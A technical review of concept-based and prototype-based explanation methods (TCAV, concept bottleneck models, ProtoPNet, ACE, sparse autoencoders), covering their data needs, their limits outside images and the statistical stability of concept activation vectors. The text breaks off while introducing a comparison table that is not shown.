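# Limits of concept-based and prototype-based explanation on small datasets and in audio, text and time series

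## How concept and prototype methods work and what they need from data

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a recording, into a prediction by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of unlabelled numbers, called its activation. Explanation methods try to connect these numbers to something people can understand. Saliency maps, a common kind of explanation, mark the pixels that most affected the output. Concept-based methods use larger units called concepts, which are properties that people can name or recognise (striped, high-pitched, polite, a sudden drop), and show how much each one influenced the model's decision. Prototype-based methods explain a prediction by showing how the input resembles cases from the training data.

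Some of these methods examine a network after training, while others build the concepts or prototypes into the network from the start. This choice affects faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. It also determines what data the method needs and when it needs them.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to an image classifier when it scores a picture as a zebra. She gathers photographs of striped things (the concept set) and random photographs (the negative set). She runs both sets through the network, records the activation $f_l(x)$ of each photograph $x$ at a chosen layer $l$, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The boundary between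 them is a flat surface in the space of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) for a concept $C$, written $v_C$, is the unit vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the concept set's side.

The next step measures how the zebra score responds to a small push along that vector. With $h_k$ for the function that turns the layer's activation into the model's raw score for class $k$, the response is a directional derivative:

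$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$$

A positive value means that a nudge towards "striped" raises the zebra score for this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs $X_k$ for which that happens:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the concept's score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of the derivative, so a concept that slightly raises the model's zebra output for every photograph gets 1.0, the same as a concept that raises it a lot. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could also use the size of the derivative.

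A linear classifier returns a direction for any two groups of pictures, even random ones, and a TCAV score computed from a direction between random groups is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random photographs, and discard the concept if a t-test does not show that the scores differ from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which "dotted" appeared important for zebras at one layer. How much a CAV changes between refits depends on the number of examples used to fit it.

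The method seems to need little data. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. They found that the concept "arms" was more important than the others, which agrees with earlier visualisations that showed a dumbbell with an arm holding it. The pictures need not come from the model's training data, and the model needs no retraining, but the analyst needs access to its activations and gradients.

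Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV scores where they could work out the right answer. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the caption matched the picture, and trained four networks on the resulting images. They then tested each network on uncaptioned pictures to see how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched this reliance. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps instead of TCAV scores identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that TCAV can be faithful, but the concepts tested were large, obvious and easy to collect examples of.

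A person sees the name and examples that the analyst chose for a concept. The analyst can check whether the name fits the CAV by sorting other pictures by their similarity to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs often wear suits and ties. A CAV represents whatever separates the example pictures from the contrast pictures, and its name may describe only part of that difference.

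### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV takes a finished model and looks for concepts in it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the concepts put there by its designer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took up an older idea of predicting concepts first and the label afterwards, and showed how to convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer so that it has one unit per concept. The model is a composition of two functions:

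$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

Here $g$ maps the input to a list of $k$ concept values, and $f$ maps those values alone to the label. In the paper's main medical example, $x$ is a knee x-ray, the ten concepts are radiologists' ratings of features such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and $y$ is the severity of arthritis.

There are three ways to train $g$ and $f$. Independent training fits $g$ on x-rays and, separately, $f$ on the radiologists' true ratings. Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ on the ratings that $g$ predicts, including their errors. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error, so a small $\lambda$ lets the model distort the concepts to reduce the label error.

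The design is attractive because it lets people intervene on a prediction. A radiologist who sees that the model has scored an artefact as a bone spur can replace that one value $\hat c_j$ with the true one, and $f$ recomputes the prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the recorded ratings. Correcting two concepts lowered the model's root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But a jointly trained model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when they corrected its concepts. Its "bone spur" value had stopped matching the true rating during training, so the correction gave $f$ an input unlike those it was trained on.

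This kind of drift is similar to leakage, the best-known weakness of CBMs. Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the label beyond what the concept itself means. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels. A model with leakage can be accurate and still mislead anyone who assumes its concept scores reflect only the concepts they are named for.

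Bottleneck models do, however, predict concepts more accurately than linear classifiers applied to a standard network. Koh and colleagues fitted such classifiers to the activations of a standard bird-identification network, much as TCAV does, to predict attributes such as wing colour. The average error was 9%, against 3% for the bottleneck models. A network that was never required to represent a concept may not encode it in a form that a linear classifier can recover.

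Each training input needs a label and a value for every concept. The x-ray collection has 36,369 data points with ten ratings each, or more than 360,000 ratings. The bird collection (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. Because the attribute labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same values, which left 200 distinct rows of concept labels, one per species.

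### Part-prototype networks

A prototype network needs no concept labels at all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, proposed the version that most later work builds on, the prototypical part network or ProtoPNet. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, and each cell of the grid holds an activation vector $z$ for one patch of the picture. The network also stores a fixed number of prototypes per class, ten in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Each prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length as $z$. The similarity between a picture and a prototype is that of the best-matching patch:

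$$s_j(x) = \max_{z \in \text{patches}(x)} \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny, so the score is large when some patch is very close to the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

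Training starts with the network and the prototypes together. Besides the usual classification error, Chen and colleagues penalise a picture that has no patch near any prototype of its own class, and a picture with a patch too near another class's prototype. At this point the prototypes are free vectors that correspond to nothing anyone could look at. The projection step changes that. It replaces each prototype of class $k$ with the nearest patch vector found in the training pictures of the same class:

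$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_k} \lVert z - p_j \rVert$$

where $\mathcal{Z}_k$ contains every patch of every training picture in class $k$. After projection each prototype is a piece of a real photograph. A last round of training adjusts only the weights of the final layer and pushes most of the links between a prototype and the other classes towards zero, so that the model argues mainly from resemblance and seldom from the lack of it.

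Projection changes the model by moving each prototype to a patch from a training image of its class. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only a little, a confident correct prediction does not change. When a class has few images, there are fewer patches to which a prototype can be moved.

The person reading the explanation sees the new picture with a box around the matching patch, next to the training picture that the prototype comes from. Chen and colleagues contrast this with explanations fitted after the fact, which take no part in the computation and so need not be faithful to it. Their argument holds for the similarity scores, which enter the prediction, but the boxes are approximations. To draw one, the method stretches the 7-by-7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and encloses the pixels in the top five per cent. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural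 Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) lists criticism of this step among the known limits of such models and uses a different technique to trace a prototype back to the input. It evaluates two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet, in which several classes can share a prototype. PIPNet also drops the stored vectors and treats the grid itself as a set of similarity maps.

ProtoPNet trains on class labels alone, without labels for parts such as heads or wings. However, it starts from filters pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and its main results on birds come from pictures cropped to the bounding boxes that CUB supplies. On those crops, its accuracy was within 3.5 percentage points of that of ordinary networks. Individual ProtoPNets reached 72.7% to 75.7% accuracy on uncropped pictures, about four to six points below the same designs on crops.

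### The other prototypical networks

Anyone searching for prototype methods that work with little data will soon meet "prototypical networks", and these are something else. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, wanted a classifier that can take on a new class from one or five examples. Their network $f_\phi$ maps each example to a vector, and the prototype of class $k$ is the mean over the handful of labelled examples $S_k$:

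$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{x_i \in S_k} f_\phi(x_i)$$

This method assigns a new input to the class with the nearest mean. It was very accurate for its time, but it doesn't explain its predictions. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) likewise distinguishes these prototypes, which suit few-shot learning, from the prototypical parts of ProtoPNet.

Prototypical networks average the vectors of a class's examples, and the mean of five vectors is usually not the vector of any actual picture. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that such an average may not correspond to a realistic image either. (With one example per class, the mean is that example, so the problem doesn't arise.) *AutoProtoNet* (Sandoval-Segura and Lawson, 2022) criticizes the original method for offering no way to see a prototype, and adds a decoder that turns the mean vector back into a picture. Its accuracy was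 70.6%, against 70.2% for the original, on a standard task with five classes and five examples of each. On a set of very small images, though, the decoded prototypes were generally too blurry to show whether the model had learned the class. The success of prototypical networks with five examples per class is therefore not evidence that ProtoPNet-style explanations work with so few.

### Extracting concepts without labels

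TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. Concept extraction instead looks for recurring patterns in a trained model's activations, which people name afterwards. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) treats this as a basic division of the field, between concepts predefined by labelled samples and concepts "mined" from the model.

The standard example is ACE (automated concept-based explanation), by Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. It starts from a trained classifier and a set of pictures of one class, 50 in their experiments, and has three steps:

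1. Segment. A fast algorithm cuts each picture into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that the large pieces catch whole objects and the small ones textures. Fifty pictures give 7,250 pieces.
2. Cluster. Each piece, enlarged to full size, goes through the network, and k-means clustering sorts the activations into 25 groups. ACE keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each group and drops groups that are small or come from only a few pictures.
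3. Score. Each surviving group serves as the example set for an ordinary TCAV score.

The method outputs a ranked list of groups of picture fragments, and the reader decides what each group shows. People can mostly do this. When 30 participants were shown six fragments, one of them from a different concept, they picked out the odd one 99% of the time, slightly more often than with hand-labelled concepts (97%). When they had to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. The method can also find concepts nobody would have tested. For the class "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, ahead of the ball, and a check of 50 training pictures found jerseys in 48.

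ACE needs no concept labels, but it does need a way to divide the input into pieces that are meaningful on their own. Distances between the network's activations must also match what people see as similar, which Ghorbani and colleagues justify by earlier findings on networks trained on large collections such as ImageNet. Finally, a concept must recur often enough to form a cluster, because the frequency filter removes rarer ones. Ghorbani and colleagues worked only on images, where they say automatic grouping into meaningful units is simple.

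### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) also extracts concepts without labels, and has become a common tool for studying language models. It is a small second network, trained to reproduce the activations of the first. Take an activation $a$ with $m$ numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $u$ of $M$ feature values, of which nearly all should be zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

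$$u = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d u + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the features, $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert u \rVert_1$. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries of $u$. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the activations of the original model, comparable to a CAV except that nobody chose the concept beforehand. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or a language model examines the inputs on which its value is highest and proposes a name.

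The SAE needs a great many unlabelled inputs. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $M = 10{,}000$, its two matrices hold 20 million weights, whereas a CAV at the same layer has 1,000. A rare property may also not get its own feature, because the SAE is trained to reconstruct activations in general.

### Two kinds of scarcity

| Method | Data it consumes | Pretrained model | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
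| TCAV | Examples of each concept, contrast examples, inputs of the class under study | Required: the model to explain | The analyst's concept name, its examples and a score |
| CBM | A class label and all concept labels for each training input | Usual, as a starting point | Named concept values, open to correction |
| ProtoPNet | A class label for each training input | Usual, as a starting point | A patch of a training case beside the matching patch |
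| ACE | Inputs of one class, no concept labels | Required: the model to explain | Groups of similar fragments, unnamed |
| SAE | Unlabelled inputs in large numbers | Required: the model to explain | The inputs that activate a feature most, named afterwards |

"Small data" can mean few training cases for the task or few labelled examples of a concept, and people often confuse the two. A hospital may have only 60 patients with a rare disease but a full set of clinical ratings for each, so the concepts are well covered. An archive of 50,000 bird recordings, sorted by species, has plenty of cases for the task but may not have a single clip marked "trill".

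The two shortages affect the methods differently. ProtoPNet would run on the archive as it is, but in the hospital its ten prototypes per class would have to come from a few dozen patients. TCAV cannot start until someone collects trills, while a lack of patients affects it mainly through the quality of the model under study. Both shortages affect a CBM directly. Koh and colleagues suggest, however, that if the concepts are good enough, extra labels on existing cases may replace some new cases. This could help in medicine, because a new case may require an invasive procedure, while a doctor who is already reading an x-ray can add a few ratings with little extra effort. Some labels also take more work than others. Schwalbe's review covers methods that need only a yes or no for each picture, and others that need an outline of the concept in every picture or a value on a continuous scale.

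The small example counts reported in this literature usually leave out the data used to pretrain the network. Thirty pictures per concept were enough for the dumbbell, but the network had already been trained on ImageNet. CUB has only about 59 photographs per species, including both training and test pictures, but the CBM and ProtoPNet both started with pretrained filters.

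## Four views on why the methods weaken

Researchers disagree about how much concept and prototype methods depend on large image collections. Some think the methods rely on features that images have and other data often lack, such as parts that people can cut out and recognise at a glance. Koh and colleagues argue that concepts direct a model to relevant features, so it should need fewer training cases, which would make the methods well suited to small datasets. Developers of newer methods expect large pretrained models to supply the missing labels and features, which would soon make the methods practical for both small datasets and data other than images. Others doubt that a concept layer is worth having when data are scarce or not visual, because a simpler model may do as well.

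### What images supply

An explanation built from parts needs parts that mean something on their own. Ghorbani and colleagues limited ACE to images because such parts are easy to find there automatically, but they expected the general idea to work for text too. Sound is harder to divide because two instruments can play at the same time and at overlapping frequencies. A rectangle cut from a spectrogram (a picture of sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and loudness as brightness) may therefore contain some of both.

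Parts of an image also keep much of their meaning when rearranged. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. The network still classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Order matters more in some other kinds of data. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and a fever after an operation means something different from a fever before it. A method that explains a prediction as an unordered collection of parts is likely to miss more in such data.

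People must also be able to recognise what they are shown. In *ConceptExplainer* (2022), Huang, Mishra and colleagues present a tool for browsing the concepts that ACE extracts. They point out that users can look directly at the image patches that make up a concept, while many other domains, such as speech recognition or time-series prediction, have no direct equivalent. Prototypes have the same limit. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), a survey, notes that examples explain a model only if people can understand the examples, and that images suit this well because people can view them. A prototype network could match a new heart trace to a real one from its training data, but a reader may not know what the two similar wavy lines have in common.

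Even with images, however, people don't always recognize a concept. When Huang and colleagues tested their tool on ten people without deep-learning expertise, the participants understood most concepts at a glance but sometimes struggled with groups of patches that had no visible pattern.

Finally, Schwalbe says that all supervised methods of this kind need rich and dense concept annotation, which takes a lot of work. People have already done much of this work for images. The Broden collection has 63,305 pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to whole scenes, although some of these concepts have only ten examples. CelebA has 202,599 portraits with 40 facial attributes. Schwalbe suggests that concepts for text and audio might be emotions, single words or typical sentence constructions, but leaves this work as an open challenge. Her review concentrates on vision and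 lists only image datasets, so it doesn't show how many concept labels exist for sound or text.

Two surveys show how strongly research has concentrated on images. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in the Bottle?*, review concept bottleneck models. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cover the wider field and tabulate separately the methods that explain a finished model. Adding up the entries in these tables gives the following counts:

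| Type of data | Concept bottleneck papers | Methods for finished models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images only | 91 | 10 |
| Text only | 5 | 1 |
| Video only | 3 | 1 |
| Tabular data only | 2 | 0 |
| Time series only | 2 | 0 |
| Graphs only | 0 | 1 |
| Images and at least one other type | 5 | 3 |
| Audio | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 16 |

Images alone account for 84% of the bottleneck papers and 10 of the 16 methods for finished models. But these counts reflect where researchers have worked, so a lack of audio papers doesn't show that the methods fail on audio. Knab and colleagues classify each paper by its original experiments and warn that some methods may apply more widely. Poeta and colleagues searched leading AI conferences and journals up to July 2023, along with work cited there, so they could easily have missed papers from specialist audio venues.

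Critics of concept-based models don't usually blame the type of data either. Sinha and Zhang discuss nine limitations, including leakage and sensitivity to small changes in the input, but they don't list small datasets or non-image data. Most of those problems also arise on images, so the view that images are special, while plausible, needs direct tests on other data.

### What concepts can save

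Koh and colleagues begin their case for concepts with how much a network can learn from each training example. If a knee x-ray is labeled only with a severity grade, the network has one number to learn from and must work out which features of the image matter. Adding ten ratings by radiologists identifies bone spurs and joint space as features that matter and gives the amount of each in that knee.

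The argument also assumes that the concepts contain everything in the input that is relevant to the label. Knab and colleagues write this assumption as

$$y \perp x \mid c$$

which means that once the concepts $c$ are known, the input $x$ provides no further information about the label $y$. If that is true, the problem splits into two easier ones. Each x-ray in the knee collection has 262,144 pixels (512 by 512, according to Schwalbe), but the second part of the bottleneck model only has to turn ten ratings into a severity grade. A linear formula for that step has just eleven numbers to fit, one weight per rating and a constant.

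Concepts can also carry over between classes. A model can learn little about what a striped wing looks like from five photographs of one bird species, but other species may have striped wings too. Once the model can detect stripes, it needs the five photographs mainly to learn which combination of attributes identifies the species.

The weak point is the assumption that the concepts are complete. If the ratings leave out something that affects the severity of arthritis, the model either loses that information or passes it through the concept scores as leakage. Someone with a small dataset may also struggle to notice an omission, because few cases would reveal it.

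Concept labels also don't ensure that a model relies on the right part of the input. Sinha and Zhang describe experiments in which researchers covered the part of a picture that showed a concept, and bottleneck models still predicted the concept. This could be a serious problem when there are few training cases, because two concepts that usually occur together are then hard to tell apart.

Bottleneck models also require more labelling, because every case needs a value for every concept. A bottleneck might halve the number of patients a hospital needs and still increase the total work. An error bound for bottleneck models addresses part of this trade-off, but how much work a label takes compared with a new case depends on the application.

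### What pretrained models can supply

Obtaining concepts involves two tasks, which Knab and colleagues call semantics and grounding. Semantics means deciding which concepts to use and what they mean. Grounding means connecting each concept to patterns in the data so the model can detect it in a new case. In the original bottleneck models, people chose and defined the concepts, and their labels made grounding possible.

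"Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" argues that pretrained models can now both propose concepts and annotate pictures with them. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about birds, diseases and household objects, so it can propose properties that distinguish the classes. A model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, can then score how well each training picture fits each property. If these scores are accurate enough, users need only class labels for their small dataset, because pretraining on a very large collection replaces concept annotation.

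A similar argument applies to prototypes. A network can first learn from unlabelled pictures to give similar activations to similar parts (self-supervised learning). A small labelled dataset is then needed only to supply the prototypes.

Researchers have taken up this approach quickly, at least for images. In the table by Knab and colleagues, none of the ten papers from 2020 to 2022 uses a language model or a vision-language model for grounding, while 33 of the 54 papers from 2025 and 2026 do. Across all years, 52 of 108 papers do.

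Of those 52 papers, however, 46 work only with images, three use text, two use video and one combines several types of data. Both time-series papers in the survey rely on ground-truth concept labels. A language model could suggest "a sudden drop" as a concept for heart data as easily as it suggests "a yellow beak" for birds, but the grounding step needs another model that can connect those words to the signal. The claim that both limits are temporary therefore depends on how well such models work outside vision.

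Sinha and Zhang also see language models as a way to reduce what they call the enormous human cost of annotation. But they list using language and vision-language models to discover concepts as a direction for future research, which is more cautious than saying the label problem is nearly solved.

### What a simpler model can already do

Suppose a clinic has 80 labelled recordings and a pretrained network that produces useful activations. The simplest option, called a plain probe, is to keep the network's weights fixed and train a linear classifier on its activations to predict the diagnosis. Anyone who inserts concepts between the activations and the diagnosis should show that the concepts add something the probe lacks.

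The case for the probe depends on whether pretrained activations already hold the relevant information in a form that a linear classifier can use. If they do, a concept layer can't add information about the recording unless it brings in knowledge from elsewhere. It can also lose information, because every extra part needs fitting or choosing, and 80 recordings leave plenty of room for error. If people also can't easily recognise the concepts, the explanation may not make up for this loss. Researchers who compared sparse autoencoders with plain probes on text models argue for the probe because they found that it generally did as well.

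Some of the literature on concepts supports this caution. Knab and colleagues say that a bottleneck with an incomplete set of concepts must perform worse than an unrestricted model. Sinha and Zhang report that models that learn their concepts without labels are especially likely to lose accuracy, because the penalties that keep the concepts interpretable also restrict what the model can learn.

Concepts can still be useful when they don't improve accuracy. A probe returns only a diagnosis, while an equally accurate bottleneck model also returns concept ratings that a doctor can check and correct. If those ratings are faithful, the bottleneck model is the better choice.

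Accuracy is the wrong test for methods that explain a finished model. TCAV leaves the model unchanged, so it can't make the predictions worse. It should be judged on whether it describes the model correctly, and this is where Poeta and colleagues see the main drawback of such methods. Because the model wasn't trained on the concepts, these methods can't guarantee that it understands or uses them.

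### Where the views are compatible

Several of these positions can be true together. Koh and colleagues are mainly concerned with a shortage of training cases, while the argument that images are special is partly about a shortage of concept labels. Concepts could well reduce the number of training cases needed for the knee x-rays, which are images with expert ratings, without doing so for a few dozen unlabelled recordings of a machine.

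Someone can also consistently think that pretrained models have largely solved the labelling problem for everyday photographs but not for electrocardiograms. The disagreement is then about how soon other fields will get models as broad as CLIP, and whether people will understand the concepts those models detect.

Better pretrained models help both the plain probe and the concept methods. A label-free bottleneck built on a strong pretrained model may beat an older network trained from scratch, but that is weak evidence that concepts help. A fair comparison uses the same pretrained activations and training cases for the probe and the bottleneck.

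### The questions on which they part

How many examples are enough depends on what one counts. Ghorbani and colleagues consider 10 to 20 examples per concept enough for a TCAV score, citing Kim and colleagues' experiments with image networks. People who think images are special would expect to need more for signals that are harder to divide into parts, or for networks with less pretraining. Even counting cases can mislead. Schwalbe notes that the knee x-rays come from 4,172 patients, or about nine x-rays per patient, and a model learns less from nine pictures of the same person's knees than from nine pictures of different people's knees.

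Testing whether a bottleneck saves data requires comparing datasets that take equal effort to produce. If a radiologist can rate ten features on 100 x-rays in the time it takes to collect and grade 300 new ones, the useful comparison is between those two datasets. Comparing 100 x-rays with ratings to the same 100 without them answers a narrower question, because it ignores the time spent on the ratings. Koh and colleagues' argument implies a gain in both tests if the concepts are good and take little enough effort to rate. Supporters of the plain probe would expect concepts to add little to pretrained activations in either test.

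Machine-made labels can be wrong even when the final prediction is right, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether to trust them. For example, CLIP might give every picture of a cardinal a high score for "red crest" because it recognises the species, even when a branch hides the crest. Checking for this requires some human labels on difficult cases. Labelling is harder for rare diseases and unusual sensors, because the pretrained model may have seen few examples of them.

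The least settled question is what counts as a concept in a signal nobody can look at. Schwalbe defines a concept as something that people can describe in natural language. Poeta and colleagues also accept clusters of similar samples and prototypes. A recurring shape in heart traces that no cardiologist has a word for is a concept only under this broader definition. The choice of definition affects what counts as success, since one person may want a named property and another may accept a group of similar traces.

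A computer can measure some concepts exactly, so people don't need to see them. Knab and colleagues observe that colour has no direct counterpart in a time series. But a time series can have other properties that a computer can measure. Poeta and colleagues review a method for graphs that uses concepts such as "this node has more than seven connections" or "this atom is oxygen". A similar concept for a patient's blood pressure might be a fall of 20% within ten minutes. This concept is precise and easy to label and explain. It is also easy to compute without a neural network, so a clinic could use it directly in a simple model.

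## How many examples it takes to locate a concept in a model

A TCAV score depends on three samples: the concept examples (10 to 30 per concept are used with image networks), the random examples used as contrast, and the inputs of the class under study. If any of the three is too small, enlarging the others doesn't make up for it.

### Why a CAV from few examples is unstable

Suppose an analyst has 20 concept examples and 20 random ones, and the layer produces 768 numbers for each input. Barring unusual coincidences, a flat boundary can separate 40 points in 768 dimensions whatever their labels, so the classifier will fit these examples perfectly even if the network has never learned the concept. Many other boundaries fit just as well, and a fresh draw of random examples would produce a different one. Only accuracy on held-out examples is informative, and 20 concept examples leave few to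 hold out. If the analyst holds out five, each error lowers the accuracy on them by 20 percentage points.

More random examples reduce this instability at a predictable rate. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept examples fixed and studied how the CAV changes with each new draw of $N$ random examples. They measured its variance by adding up the variances of all its entries. For CAVs fitted by logistic regression, a common linear classifier, they proved that

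$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

Here $v_N$ is the vector fitted with $N$ random examples, and $v_\infty$ is the vector that unlimited random examples would give. The formula means that for large $N$ the error is roughly normally distributed and its variance shrinks as $1/N$, so ten times as many random examples cut the typical error to about a third. The proof assumes that the limit $v_\infty$ exists and that random examples surround the average concept example in every direction.

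The reason for the $1/N$ rate is easiest to see with a simpler way of fitting a CAV, the difference of means. This method subtracts the average activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples. With the concept examples fixed, only the second average varies, so

$$\text{Var}(v_N) = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

where $\text{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ is the total variance of the activations of random examples.

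Wenkmann and Garreau checked the rate with $N$ between 10 and 300, fitting 50 CAVs at each value and repeating the procedure ten times. They tested image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from a table, language models applied to film reviews, and models that combine images with text. The variance fell roughly as $1/N$ in all of them. They didn't test audio or time series, but the argument about averages doesn't depend on the type of data. The value of the numerator varies with the type of data, and they advise measuring it again for each new model or layer.

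Concept activation vectors were fitted for positive, negative and neutral adjectives in one layer of BERT, a language model. With the difference of means, their variance was about $2.42/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. The variance falls from 0.242 at $N = 10$ to 0.008 at $N = 300$, which makes the typical error about 5.5 times smaller. Going from 10 to 50 random examples achieves 83% of that reduction in variance.

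Logistic regression did less well in the same layer. Its fitted curve was $4.02/N + 0.121$, so the variance fell only from 0.52 to 0.13 over the same range. The constant 0.121 is a floor that the theorem doesn't predict, although the theorem describes very large $N$ and the experiment stopped at 300. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means for anyone who needs a stable vector. That method is also about 46 times faster on average, according to earlier work they cite.

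### What random examples cannot replace

The theorem assumes a fixed set of concept examples, so the limit $v_\infty$ depends on those examples. Suppose the only 20 clips of trills in a bird archive come from the same microphone. Adding random recordings from other microphones will make the CAV more stable, but its direction may represent the microphone as much as the trill. The $1/N$ result does not show whether 20 examples represent the concept.

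Even without such a bias, a small concept set adds variance of its own. If the $n$ concept examples are also a random sample, the variance for the difference of means has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_x)}{n} + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

Suppose both numerators are 2.42, as for the random examples in BERT. With 20 concept examples and 300 random ones, the variance is 0.121 + 0.008 = 0.129. Unlimited random examples would remove only the 0.008, while 20 more concept examples would lower the total to 0.069. Real concept examples are probably more alike than random text, which would make the first term smaller, but adding random examples still wouldn't reduce that term.

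In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples while keeping the procedure for random examples fixed. Larger concept sets generally gave more stable CAVs in all four kinds of data. The researchers warn that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly. They drew every subset from the same pool, so their test couldn't reveal a bias that the whole pool shares.

### Why TCAV scores can stop improving

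A CAV can become more stable while the TCAV score computed from it does not. If an input's sensitivity (the directional derivative along the CAV) is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign, which switches the input between counting fully for the concept and not counting at all.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, describe this with a simple model. They treat an input's measured sensitivity as normally distributed around a true value $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The probability that the measured sensitivity is positive is then

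$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\mu$ is one twentieth of $\sigma$, the sign is right 69% of the time with 100 examples and 98% of the time with 1,600. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, the probability stays at 50% however many examples there are. All the class inputs share one CAV, so their errors are linked and don't necessarily cancel out.

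For logistic regression in another layer of BERT, Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curve for the variance of the TCAV score was $0.329/N + 0.0226$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24 at $N = 10$ and 0.15 at $N = 300$. More random examples would barely reduce it further, so a concept that scores 0.65 in one run could easily score 0.5 or 0.8 in the next. With the difference of means in the same layer, however, the fitted curve fell almost to zero as $N$ grew, and the standard deviation at $N = 300$ was about 0.04.

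Averaging the scores from $s$ independent runs divides the variance by $s$, because the random errors of separate runs partly cancel. If one run has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.03. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this on images by dividing 2,000 random examples among different numbers of runs. They therefore recommend several runs of modest size for a stable TCAV score, and as many random examples as possible in a single run for a stable CAV.

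Neither approach helps with a shortage of class inputs. With 20 inputs, the TCAV score from one run can move only in steps of 0.05. Averaging over many runs with new random examples can give a value between those steps, such as 0.72, but it still describes the same 20 inputs. If 70% of all possible inputs in the class have positive sensitivity, the share in a random sample of 20 has a standard error of about 0.10. The t-test that Kim and colleagues use compares scores across sets of random examples, so it doesn't account for this error. A very small p-value can show that a concept matters for these 20 patients without showing that it matters for patients with the disease in general.

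### Counting weak evidence as weak

Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. In their method, α-TCAV, an input with a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. For $m$ class inputs, the practical version of the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of the input's sensitivity across different draws of the examples, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score rises around zero. (The α in the name corresponds to $\kappa/\tau_i$.) A very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming the normal model and no prior expectation about its value. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the expected score matches the average of $s$ ordinary runs, and under the model its variance is no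 larger.

Schnoor and colleagues therefore reject the advice to divide the examples among several runs. Dividing them leaves fewer examples for each run, which makes its CAV noisier and pulls the expected score towards 0.5. The table gives the results of their formulas for a budget of 400 examples and two individual inputs, with true sensitivities of $0.1\sigma$ and zero.

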